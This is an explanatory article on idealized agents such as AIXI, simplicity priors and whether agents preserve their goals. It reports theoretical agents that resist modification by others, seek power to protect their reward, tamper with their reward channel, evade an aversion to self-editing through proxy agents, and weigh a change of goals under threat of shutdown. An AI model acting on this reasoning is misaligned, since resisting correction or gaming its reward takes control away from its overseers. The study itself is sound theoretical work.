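# Idealized agents that keep their goals: simplicity, goal preservation and the price in capability

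## Simplicity, goals and the question of keeping them

An idealized agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker with unlimited time, memory and computing power. Theorists use such models to work out how a perfect reasoner would act, before asking how people or machines fall short. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI gives more weight to simple explanations of what it observes than to complicated ones. It receives its goal from outside, as a reward signal.

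In July 2024 Richard Ngo, an AI alignment researcher, asked how this conception of an ideal agent would change if conserving existing goals were a constraint as important as simplicity. The idea behind the question is that an agent that can change itself has a reason to protect its current goals, because it might stop pursuing them after a change, and that it might accept being less intelligent in order to keep them. No single formal theory answers Ngo's question, but several answer part of it, and they share a small vocabulary.

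### Agents and what they want

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, set out the usual model. In each round, the agent picks an action and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever reaches the agent's senses. The record of actions and percepts so far is the history. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history, including those that never occur. A utility function formally represents the agent's goal by giving every history a number, with higher numbers for histories the agent prefers.

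The agent does not know which history will come about. Its beliefs $\nu$ and its policy $\pi$ together give each possible history $h$ a probability $\nu^\pi(h)$, and the expected utility of the policy is the average of the utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

$$V^\pi = \sum_h \nu^\pi(h)\,U(h)$$

An ideal agent follows the policy for which this number is highest.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give an example with two actions. Action 1 safely gives a reward of 1 in every round. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a one-half chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. Rewards have weight 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. This cautious policy is better than always choosing action 2,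 which is worth 2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + …) = 2/3.

A second agent has exactly the same beliefs, but values the larger payment at 4. The risky policy is worth 4/3 to this agent, so it gambles. It chooses differently from the first agent because it has a different goal. If something rewrote the first agent's utility function into the second's, the first agent, judging by its current goal, would see this as a loss of a third of its expected utility.

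In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that AIXI comes from, part of each percept is a numerical reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Utility functions are more general. Everitt and colleagues point out that they can also refer to the agent's own actions, which a bare reward signal cannot do. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to a wide class of utility functions, partly because developers may want to specify an AI system's goal directly.

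### Measuring simplicity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. In symbols,

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\mathrm{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

where $U$ (here a machine, no longer a utility function) is a fixed universal computer, one that can imitate any other computer.

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) compare a thousand 9s in a row with a random thousand-digit number. Both are equally long when written out, but a one-line loop of 32 characters, or about 256 bits at eight bits a character, can print the 9s. No program that prints the random number is much shorter than one that contains the number itself, and a thousand random decimal digits carry about 3,322 bits. A description has to pick out just one number, so the short phrase "a random thousand-digit number" doesn't qualify, because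 it fits a vast range of them.

The simplicity prior turns this measure into a degree of belief. Before any evidence comes in, it gives a hypothesis $\nu$ about the world the weight

$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

so that each extra bit halves the weight, and ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed the idea in the 1960s. One way to see why the weight takes this form is to imagine someone writing programs by tossing a coin for each bit: a particular program of length $\ell$ then turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The article *Randomness* uses this to compare cause with chance. A regular string of $n$ bits is about $2^{n-\ell}$ times likelier to have come from a short program of length $\ell$ than from coin tosses that happened to spell it out. For the thousand 9s the exponent is roughly 3,066.

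Even in the theory built around simplicity, however, evidence can outweigh it. The prior gives every computable hypothesis some weight, and a hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival becomes more probable than the rival once it makes the observations more than 1,024 times as likely.

A known weakness of the measure is that program length depends on the programming language. If a short program can translate one language into another, any object's complexity in the two languages differs by at most the length of the translator, so theorists say that the measure is fixed "up to a constant". The larger the constant, the less reassuring this is. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, however irregular, a universal machine could be designed to give it a complexity of 1. They set such machines aside as unnatural, while admitting that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural".

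*Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) adds that the constant matters less as strings get longer, but that in practice it can be arbitrarily large. For an irregular 18-bit string such as 011001011010110101, the choice of machine can easily determine how complex the string appears. Goals may well be short in this sense, in which case a claim about which goal is simplest depends more on the choice of language than a claim about the simplest theory of a large body of data does. Calculation can't settle such disputes in general, because no program computes $K$ for every string.

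### What simplicity applies to

A preference for simplicity could apply to an agent's model of the world, to its goal or to its policy. Much of the disagreement over Ngo's question arises because writers differ on which of these they mean.

In AIXI, the preference for simplicity applies to beliefs about the world, not to the choice of a goal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as initially giving exponentially more weight to simple environments and simple reward functions. The agent does not know in advance what will earn reward and has to learn it, so the weight it gives each reward function is also a belief about the world.

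Goals often look simpler than the behaviour that serves them. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, likewise say that a reward function usually describes a task much more succinctly than a policy does.

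This is only a tendency. Everitt and colleagues note that any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that takes its maximum value whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. Such a utility function is about as complicated as the policy itself.

The comparison also depends on whether running time counts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that policies which come close to maximizing reward have short descriptions. This is compatible with the airport example, despite appearances, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores speed. A program that searches through all policies for one that scores well on a goal is short but far too slow to be practical. A driver who has to turn left or right within a second needs ready-made knowledge of the streets, and storing that knowledge takes space.

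The simplicity of an environment does not determine the simplicity of a good policy either. In *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, Hernández-Orallo (2013) observes that a very complex task may have an easy solution, while a game with a few simple rules may demand very intricate play. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers applying the prior to policies directly. The agent has beliefs about its own actions as well as its percepts, and each pairing of a policy $\pi$ with an environment $\nu$ gets the weight $2^{-K(\pi)}\,2^{-K(\nu)}$, so the agent expects its own behaviour to be simple.

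The difference between a goal and a policy matters to anyone who wants to preserve one of them. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats the two as competing descriptions of the same system, either as a "device" that maps inputs to outputs or as an "agent" that optimizes a function. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is from the system's behaviour alone.

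Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour reveals little about an agent's goal, even if we assume it has one. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy, with all the person's biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly could explain it in at least three ways. The planner might choose the best immediate action, with a reward for every action the person takes. It might choose the *worst* action, with the same rewards made negative. Or it might ignore rewards and carry out the policy, with no goal at all. All three explanations are nearly as simple as the policy itself, so a preference for simplicity cannot identify the true goal or even distinguish it from its opposite. An agent could therefore lose its goal and still behave the same in every familiar situation, and the difference would show only when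 its planning improved.

### Goals and the terms they are stated in

An agent's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to model the world, and its utility function usually assigns values to them. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. Its model of the world is now better, but its utility function no longer refers to anything in that model, so the agent has to translate its goal before it can plan again.

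AIXI avoids this problem by stating its goal purely in terms of percepts. The set of possible percept sequences stays the same however much the agent revises its theories, so a goal such as "maximize the number arriving on this channel" never needs translation. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about changes in the world, for which the reward is only a proxy, and the agent may find it easier to tamper with the proxy than to make those changes.

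An agent's ontology also affects how simple a goal looks, much as the choice of programming language affects the length of a program. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" is a short description for an agent whose model includes rooms and temperatures. An agent that models the world only in terms of quantum fields would need a long definition of each. So a goal that seems to have become simpler may be the same goal described in different terms.

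### Constraints, penalties and forgone gains

Ngo's question speaks of a constraint, and the word covers two different things. A hard constraint rules an option out whatever its benefits. A penalty lowers the option's score, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Let $V$ be an option's expected utility and $D$ some measure of how much the option changes the agent's goal. The hard constraint and the penalty are then, in that order,

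$$\max V \ \text{ subject to } \ D \le d \qquad\qquad \max\,(V - \lambda D)$$

where $d$ is the most change the agent tolerates and $\lambda$ is the price it puts on each unit of change.

Suppose an agent can stay as it is, with $V = 1$ and $D = 0$, or accept an upgrade with $V = 1.5$ and $D = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the upgrade scores 0.7 and the agent declines. If the upgrade has $V = 10$ instead, it scores 9.2, so the agent accepts and its goal changes. Under a hard constraint with $d = 0$, the agent declines both upgrades. The simplicity prior behaves like a penalty, because evidence can overcome it. A demand for goal conservation on a par with simplicity would presumably be a penalty too, though the wording of the question does not settle this.

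Everitt and colleagues consider a utility function that punishes every self-modification. They note that some modifications are harmless and useful, such as those that speed up the agent's computations while leaving its behaviour essentially the same, and that it may be hard to write a utility function that permits only the harmless, useful ones. Cohen and colleagues discuss a related precaution, keeping an agent close to a policy that people already trust. They call it a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophe, but say it limits the upside because the agent gives up the policies that would score highest.

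In such cases the agent has a forgone capability gain, an improvement in its power to achieve things that it turns down to protect its goal. People face the same choice. Suppose a doctor cures 100 patients a year and cares about nothing else at work. A new drug would sharpen her mind enough to cure 150, but it may also change what she cares about, in which case she will leave medicine and cure nobody. If the chance of that is two in five, she can expect to cure 90 patients a year on the drug, so wanting to cure people is reason enough to refuse it. If the chance is one in five, the expected number is 120, and her present goal favors taking the drug. She will then refuse only if keeping that goal matters to her apart from the patients it leads her to cure.

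## How AIXI separates simple beliefs from given goals

The case for keeping simplicity out of an agent's goal starts with how simplicity helps the agent predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) restates a standard result about agents that mix many hypotheses. If $\mu$ is the true environment and $w_\mu$ is its initial weight, the agent's total prediction loss over its whole life is at most proportional to $\log(1/w_\mu)$. With the simplicity prior, $\log(1/w_\mu)$ is $K(\mu)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, so the limit is twice as high in a 200-bit world as in a 100-bit one. An agent that favors simple hypotheses therefore learns quickly if its world is simple.

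Goals don't benefit from simplicity the way beliefs do. No observation can show that a utility function is false, and there is no true goal for a simple one to approximate. An agent that replaced its goal with a shorter one would do worse by its original goal. On this view, the goal is a parameter that the builder sets and the agent's reasoning does not change.

### The decision rule

AIXI's rule, which *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives in full, keeps the two apart. In round $t$ the agent takes the action

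$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

where

$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

Each $a$ is an action and each $e$ is a percept, which contains a reward $r$. Round $m$ is the last one the agent plans for. Each sum averages over the possible percepts, and each $\max$ assumes that the agent will then take the best action. The double bar means that an environment takes the actions as input and assigns probabilities only to the percepts. The mixture $\xi$ is what AIXI believes. Every $\nu$ assigns probabilities to past percepts as well as future ones, so an environment that made the actual past unlikely contributes little, which is how evidence changes AIXI's beliefs. The rewards are a plain sum outside $\xi$, which is the only place $K$ appears.

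Suppose that AIXI faces two levers and considers only three environments. (Real programs would be longer, but only the differences in length affect the choice.)

| Environment | Length | Relative weight | Left lever pays | Right lever pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 11 bits | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| C | 13 bits | 1 | 3 | 0 the first time, then 8 |

With one round to play, the left lever is worth 3 and the right lever is worth 4/13 × 8, or about 2.5, so AIXI pulls the left lever.

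With two rounds, pulling left first teaches AIXI nothing, because the left lever gives 3 in all three environments. Pulling left twice gives a total of 6. If AIXI pulls right first, it has a 4/13 chance of receiving 8, which happens only in B, so it then pulls right again and finishes with 16. Otherwise it receives nothing and rules out B, leaving A and C at odds of 8 to 1. Another right pull would then have an expected reward of only 8/9, so it pulls left for 3. The expected total from pulling right first is 4/13 × 16 + 9/13 × 3 = 7. Since this is more than 6, AIXI pulls right first, even though that lever gives nothing under its most probable hypothesis.

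If AIXI valued the reward of 8 at only 5, starting on the right would be worth 67/13, or about 5.2, so it would start on the left. Its weights would still be 8, 4 and 1.

### What the rule leaves out

AIXI does not need to protect its goal. Every $\max$ in its rule, down to the last round, applies to the same sum of rewards, so the agent plans as if it will always choose as AIXI does. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons while nothing in the game can reach the player. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" and add that they must be larger than the environment they reason about. AIXI's goal also survives any change of ontology because it is defined in terms of percepts.

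AIXI has this immunity because its hypotheses leave out changes to its own program. A third lever could pay 5 once and also overwrite the agent's program with an idle one that earns nothing. If AIXI's hypotheses cover only what the levers pay, it values this lever at 5 + 3 = 8, because it assumes it will pull the left lever next. It therefore chooses the third lever and ends up with 5, although it could have expected 7 from the right lever.

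AIXI could learn to avoid such a lever. Cole Wyeth, a theorist who works on these models, points out that an AIXI which observes its own actuators can discover that some events make them stop carrying out its choices. The rule can therefore describe this kind of failure, but not a change in the standard by which AIXI chooses. Nate Soares, another researcher, has argued that this makes AIXI a poor model for studying self-modification. Wyeth agrees that we can't learn about self-improvement from AIXI, but thinks an optimal agent would not need to improve itself.

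AIXI keeps the goal of maximizing its reward, which is probably not the goal its builder had in mind. Suppose a woman rewards it for clean floors and later rewards it for dirty ones instead. AIXI learns the new pattern and dirties the floors. It would have resisted the change beforehand only if it expected the new arrangement to bring less reward. AIXI has reason to protect its supply of reward, and Wyeth and Hutter think this would arguably lead it to seek power to its creators' detriment, whatever form of reward they chose.

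### Goals other than reward

Wyeth and Hutter therefore let AIXI maximize a utility function over whole histories, whose percepts need not contain rewards. Their framework includes AI researcher Laurent Orseau's "knowledge-seeking" agents, which get utility from surprising percepts and so explore for its own sake. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility under the same mixture $\xi$. The simplicity weights still apply to environments but not to the utility function, so a complicated goal carries no penalty.

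Some hypotheses are programs that print, say, a hundred percepts and then compute forever without printing another. No algorithm can find and discard them all, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. For an agent that collects rewards, the convention is to count the rewards received before the history breaks off. With a general utility function, someone has to decide what such a history is worth.

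Suppose a plan leads with probability 0.7 to a history worth 10, and the other 0.3 is missing. One reading is that the agent has a 0.3 chance of dying. If its utility function gives the broken-off history a value of 4, the plan is worth 8.2. On another reading the missing probability stands for ignorance about what comes next. The agent could scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1, which makes the plan worth 10. Or it could use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that works even when probabilities do not add up. For utilities that are never negative,

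$$\oint U\,d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(U \ge b)\,db$$

For every level $b$, the agent takes the probability it can count on for reaching at least $b$, then adds up these probabilities over all levels. If no history is worth less than 1, this probability is 1 for levels up to 1, and in this example it is 0.7 for levels from 1 to 10. The plan is then worth 1 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.3, the same as if the missing 0.3 had gone to the worst possible continuation.

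The choice of reading can reverse a decision even when the agent's beliefs and rewards stay the same. In Wyeth and Hutter's example of the safe and the risky action, the safe policy is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3 if silence means death. But the only rewards in that example are 1 and 2, so on the Choquet reading the worst that can follow a silence is a reward of 1 in every remaining round. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, so the agent chooses it.

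The two readings agree when the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst possible future is then a run of zeros. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with death. They also concede that ignorance alone does not justify expecting the worst. So assigning a value to every complete history does not fully specify the agent's goal.

Some goals leave the agent with no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that is rewarded only the first time it presses a button, and the reward is $1 - 1/t$ if it presses in round $t$. Pressing in round 10 earns 0.9 and pressing in round 11 earns about 0.909. The agent can always earn more by waiting another round, but it earns nothing if it never presses. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists whenever the utility function is continuous, meaning that two histories which agree for long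 enough have nearly the same utility. The utility function in the button example is not continuous, because a history in which the agent never presses is worth 0, while one in which it first presses after a million rounds is worth almost 1. Continuity is a separate condition from simplicity, since a continuous utility function may have no short description or be impossible to write as a program.

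AIXI remains uncomputable with these goals too, but part of the calculation is slightly easier to approximate than one might expect. Wyeth and Hutter consider continuous, non-negative utility functions that a program can approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value but leave the remaining error unknown. They prove that a program can then approximate the highest achievable Choquet value in the same way. This may fail if the absence of further input is treated as death and rewards can be negative. The gain is modest because the known approximations to AIXI need only a weaker property.

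### Putting the agent inside its world

Changing the utility function still leaves AIXI outside its environment. Meulemans and colleagues move the agent inside by having it form beliefs about "universes", each combining an environment with the agent's own policy. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and gives simpler universes more weight.

An agent's predictions can become accurate only if the true universe is among its hypotheses. Ordinary AIXI considers only environments that a program can produce or approximate from below. Its own behaviour is harder to compute than that, so its hypotheses don't include a world with another AIXI in it. Adding the missing policy doesn't help, because the larger set of hypotheses changes the agents' beliefs and so their best policies, which may again be missing. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem by proving that there is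 a predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

Embedded agents treat their own actions as evidence about the rest of the world. Two copies of one agent might play a game in which each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent defects if it treats its choice as independent of its copy's, but an embedded agent expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. The simplicity prior favors such expectations because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. If an agent takes 100 bits to describe and "another one like it" takes 10, the description of the universe with similar agents is 90 bits shorter, so that universe starts with $2^{90}$ times the weight.

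In this framework, simplicity affects what an agent believes about itself, but its goal is still to maximize expected reward. The agent can now consider the hypothesis that it will stand idle after pulling the third lever. If it believes this, and values actions by what it predicts it will do afterwards, it values the lever at only 5 and doesn't pull it.

How far this extends to repeated self-improvement is an open question. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* raises the question for reflective AIXI, an earlier variant of AIXI that can also reason about agents as powerful as itself. Like the original, reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what it would gain from improving itself.

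Embedding can also damage an agent's ability to learn. The same work examines the most direct method, in which one simplicity-weighted predictor covers actions and percepts as a single sequence. In an environment where the reward always equals the agent's last action, some sequences of actions keep the predictor from ever becoming reliably confident of this pattern, which a human would notice at once. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment. However, the damaging sequences come from an adversary, and nobody knows whether such an agent would ever produce one itself.

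### Dependence on the prior

AIXI is optimal relative to its own prior, which depends on a choice of programming language. For pure prediction, that choice shifts the error bounds only by a constant, but no such theorem is known for AIXI. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky or malicious choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

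The lever example shows how this can happen. Add an environment D, in which pulling the right lever permanently stops both levers from giving any reward. Most languages would presumably make D longer than A, but suppose that in some language D takes only 9 bits, while the other three environments keep their lengths. D then has a relative weight of 16, and the value of starting on the right falls from 7 to 91/29, or about 3.1, so AIXI now pulls left. The left lever never produces evidence against D, so AIXI never tries the right one. Planning further ahead doesn't help, because over many rounds the expected reward is about 2.2 per round for the right lever and 3 for the left. A predictor that watched somebody else try the right lever would reject D after a pull or two.

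Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. Even a policy that looks foolish earns high reward in some environment. This weakens the separation between beliefs and goals, at least in behaviour. An AIXI agent whose prior gives enough weight to environment D acts just like an agent that prefers the left lever, so a builder could control its behaviour by changing its prior and not its goal.

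Wyeth does not see the result as a defect. He thinks that a choice of language always contains some knowledge about the world, and that an agent is right to refuse experiments that look too dangerous. He also thinks its builders can correct its mistakes by giving it a record of the experience it lacks. But to do this, the builders have to know which of its beliefs are mistaken.

### The dispute over AIXI's relevance

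*From AGI to ASI* treats Universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, as the well-understood endpoint of machine intelligence. Ngo doubts that this endpoint reveals much about the agents that come before it. He prefers to think of an agent as a coalition of subagents that cooperate and compete, each with smaller subagents of its own. One of his reasons is that agents express their beliefs and goals in the same concepts, so a change in those concepts changes both, which counts against treating goals as separate from beliefs. In *Coalitional agency* he links this picture to goal preservation. He had argued that AIs' goals would become more systematized as the AIs became more intelligent, and he says that one thing that might stop this is the AIs' efforts to protect their existing goals.

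Wyeth heard Ngo speak at a conference, understood him to claim that AIXI is irrelevant to understanding agency, and wrote a reply. He objected that if every agent consists of subagents, the division never ends. There are also useful agents with no subagents, such as a basic chess engine that searches through moves and scores positions by a fixed formula. A computable approximation of AIXI has learned a variety of games from scratch with only a reward signal as its goal. Wyeth accepts that an agent may have parts, but expects selection to turn them into components of a single maximizer. His example is the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms that behaves so much like one animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish.

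Ngo answered that the division ends with subagents whose tasks are too simple to require new concepts. One might only pick up a cup within the next second, with a utility of 1 for success, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking the cup over. He agreed that coalitions and AIXI-like agents converge in the limit of optimality. But he thinks AIXI becomes relevant only when agents can plan in the real world as precisely as the program Stockfish plans in chess, a level he places well beyond superintelligence. Until then, an agent needs parts that can object to a clever plan based on experience, even when they can't refute it in the plan's own terms.

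Wyeth's examples show that an agent can have a separate goal. But in chess the programmers supply the concepts in which the goal is stated, and Ngo's argument concerns agents that have to invent their own. Wyeth said he found Ngo's model plausible if Ngo was claiming only that coalitions are a robust way of acting approximately like an agent with beliefs and a goal, and asked whether that was the claim. Ngo said no. He argued that agents with separate beliefs and goals, as theorists now define them, cannot learn new concepts, so nobody yet knows what it would mean to approximate one in realistic conditions. Wyeth later wrote that he was increasingly convinced that Bayesianism, the theory of belief on which AIXI rests, is not a complete theory of intelligence, but he was still not convinced that coalitions are the right replacement.

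## Goal preservation as a consequence of pursuing the current goal

An agent that judges the future by its present goal already has a reason to keep that goal. If it wants to win chess games, it can expect to win fewer of them after a change to its program that makes it want something else. On this view, Ngo's extra constraint is unnecessary, because an agent that pursues a goal competently will protect that goal anyway.

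In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He called this one of several "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books at a malicious arsonist's suggestion. The agent's future self would then work against everything it now cares about.

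The same reasoning makes an agent want to improve itself. A faster algorithm helps the agent for the rest of its existence, but a mistake that changes its goal does damage for just as long. Omohundro therefore expects such agents to study themselves in detail before they change anything. He also expects them to write their goals out clearly, because later versions will make further changes and need to know which goal those changes should serve.

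He doubts that builders could stop this by giving an agent an aversion to changing itself. An agent that felt nauseous about editing its source code would treat the nausea as a problem to solve. It could build proxy agents to run the improved computations, or add a new layer on top of its old software and edit only that layer. A conservation constraint could fail in the same way if it forbids a type of action rather than the loss that makes the action bad. The agent would then have a reason to look for actions the rule doesn't cover.

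*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's tendency to preserve its final goals, the ones it values for their own sake. An intelligent agent will still routinely change its subgoals as it learns. Bostrom considers preserving final goals in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a software agent that can copy itself or switch bodies may not care whether a particular copy lasts, as long as something keeps pursuing its goal.

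### When an agent would change its own goal

Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because the utility function physically exists. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, as in "the total time for which my stored utility function is zero", so that the agent could satisfy it only by overwriting the stored function. An agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and show this desire to its opponent as a deterrent, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman. And an agent might delete part of its utility function to save storage space.

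The storage case is the one in which an agent simplifies its own goal, to free memory. Suppose a clause in its utility function matters only in an emergency with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, in which the agent would lose 500 units of utility without the clause. Keeping the clause is then worth 0.05 units. The agent deletes it if the freed memory would bring in 0.2 units, and keeps it if the memory would bring in only 0.01. The agent thus penalizes complexity in its goal, and uses that same goal to determine the size of the penalty. However, it deletes only what it expects never to need, and Omohundro thinks the situation is unlikely to come up.

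Bostrom's similar list includes the resources needed to store a goal. He also generalizes the revenge case to any situation in which others can see an agent's goals. For example, an agent might adopt the final goal of honoring its commitments because nobody would otherwise make deals with it. The agent may also want to satisfy or frustrate other people's preferences about its goals. Or its goal may be partly about which goals it has, as when someone wants to become a compassionate person.

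A later paper, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), includes agents under pressure among the exceptions. A very poor system might accept payment to take on the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather keep part of its original goals than be destroyed. Suppose a chess robot expects to play 1,000 more games, but there is a 90% chance that its owners will switch it off unless it agrees to care equally about checkers. It can expect 100 games of chess if it refuses and 500 if it agrees. It should therefore agree, although it would have resisted the same change without the threat.

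In all these cases, the agent judges that adopting a different goal would better serve its current one. So "keep your goal" is only a rule of thumb, though usually a good one, and the underlying principle is that the agent should judge every change by its current goal. This principle is harder to apply to humans. Bostrom gives the example of a person who decides to have a child, expecting to value the child for its own sake but not particularly valuing it yet. He suggests that such a person may already want to become someone who cares about another in this way, in which case the change serves an existing goal.

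### A model of agents that rewrite themselves

Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics and found that it depends on how the agent calculates value. In their model, every action has two parts:

$$a_t = (\check a_t,\ \pi_{t+1}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad a_t = (\check a_t,\ u_{t+1})$$

The first part, $\check a_t$, affects the world, for example by moving a chess piece. The second part sets the policy $\pi$ or the utility function $u$ that the agent will use in the next round. An agent that rewrites its utility function then follows whatever policy is best according to the new one. An agent can also leave itself unchanged by selecting the policy or utility function it already has.

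The agent can rewrite itself in any way, in any round, without penalty, and it knows exactly what each rewrite does. Real agents have fewer opportunities to rewrite themselves, so a proof that this agent refrains from harmful rewrites should apply to real agents too. The model assumes that utilities and beliefs do not depend on the record of rewrites, so a rewrite matters only through its effect on the agent's later actions. The model also leaves out other people who might edit the agent's code, so only the agent can change itself.

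Each round has a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rounds count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a utility of 1 in every round gives a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the maximum for any history. In general, the maximum is $1/(1-\gamma)$.

An agent in this position has to settle which utility function judges its future, and which policy it should expect to be acting in that future. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of doing this. Write $\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}$ for an average over futures in which the current policy goes on choosing the actions, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}$ for an average over futures in which rewritten policies really do take over. The value of an action in round $t$ is then one of

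$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}$$

where every utility function is applied to the history up to round $k$.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects actions from | Attitude to rewriting itself | Main danger |
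|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its current policy (its future policy gives the same result) | seeks it | cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | its current utility function | its current policy | indifferent | damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | its current utility function | its future policy | avoids harmful changes | resists modification by others |

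### What the three agents do

The running example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves such as "Knight F3" into a text interface. After each move it receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, and its utility is that reward. Because of a bug in the interface, a certain command will replace the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1.

A hedonistic agent types the command that rewrites its utility function. If honest play would earn it 0.6 a round, playing honestly is worth 6 in total at $\gamma = 0.9$. After the rewrite it will score every situation as 1, so the rewrite is worth 10. Theorem 14 generalizes this by showing that a policy that always selects the constant utility function is optimal for a hedonistic agent in every situation, because it collects the maximum possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Everitt and colleagues add that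 the result still holds if the agent correctly predicts how its future self will act. Once it has changed, the agent no longer has a reason to avoid losing at chess. In the worst case it cares only about surviving so that it can keep receiving its score, and it may be hard to stop.

An ignorant agent is indifferent to typing the command. Theorem 15 compares two policies that are identical except for the rewrite they make in the current round. The ignorant agent predicts the future as if its current policy will choose all its later actions, whichever rewrite it makes. It therefore predicts the same actions, percepts and utilities for both policies and assigns them the same value. The agent might make a strong chess move and, in the same action, turn itself into a program that resigns every later game. AIXI made this kind of mistake with the third lever in the previous section. Everitt and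 colleagues note that agents built on the assumption that their actions cannot affect themselves are typically ignorant.

A realistic agent sees that its future self would be content with any chess move at all and would win fewer games. By its current utility function that is a loss, so it leaves the bug alone. Theorem 16 covers the general case. If the agent's first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by the realistic value function, then in every later round, whatever percepts $e$ have arrived, the policy it has by then satisfies

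$$Q_1^{\text{realistic}}(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1^{\text{realistic}}(h\,\pi_1(h))$$

where $h$ is the history so far. So its successor's choice is exactly as good by the original goal as the choice the original agent would have made.

The proof goes round by round. Suppose the agent has acted optimally up to now and is about to install a successor that would choose badly after some possible percept. If it installed $\pi_1$ instead, it would do at least as well after every percept and strictly better after that one. The agent assigns every percept a positive probability, so installing $\pi_1$ has a strictly higher expected value. Installing the bad successor is therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is acting optimally.

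Everitt and colleagues admit that it is nearly tautological for a realistic agent to perform well according to its original goal, since its value function measures exactly that. The theorem extends this guarantee to a chain of successors of any length. The guarantee covers only histories that can actually occur, so a successor may have terrible plans for situations that the agent will never meet.

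The theorem also does not protect the agent's percepts. The chess agent's utility is the reward that arrives on its channel, and nothing in the proof prevents it from altering the chess program to send a reward of 1 whatever happens on the board, while leaving its utility function intact. Omohundro describes a robot that wants to make its register of games won as large as possible and can do so by simply incrementing the register. He thinks the problem disappears if the goal refers to what happens in the world, though such a goal depends on the agent's ontology.

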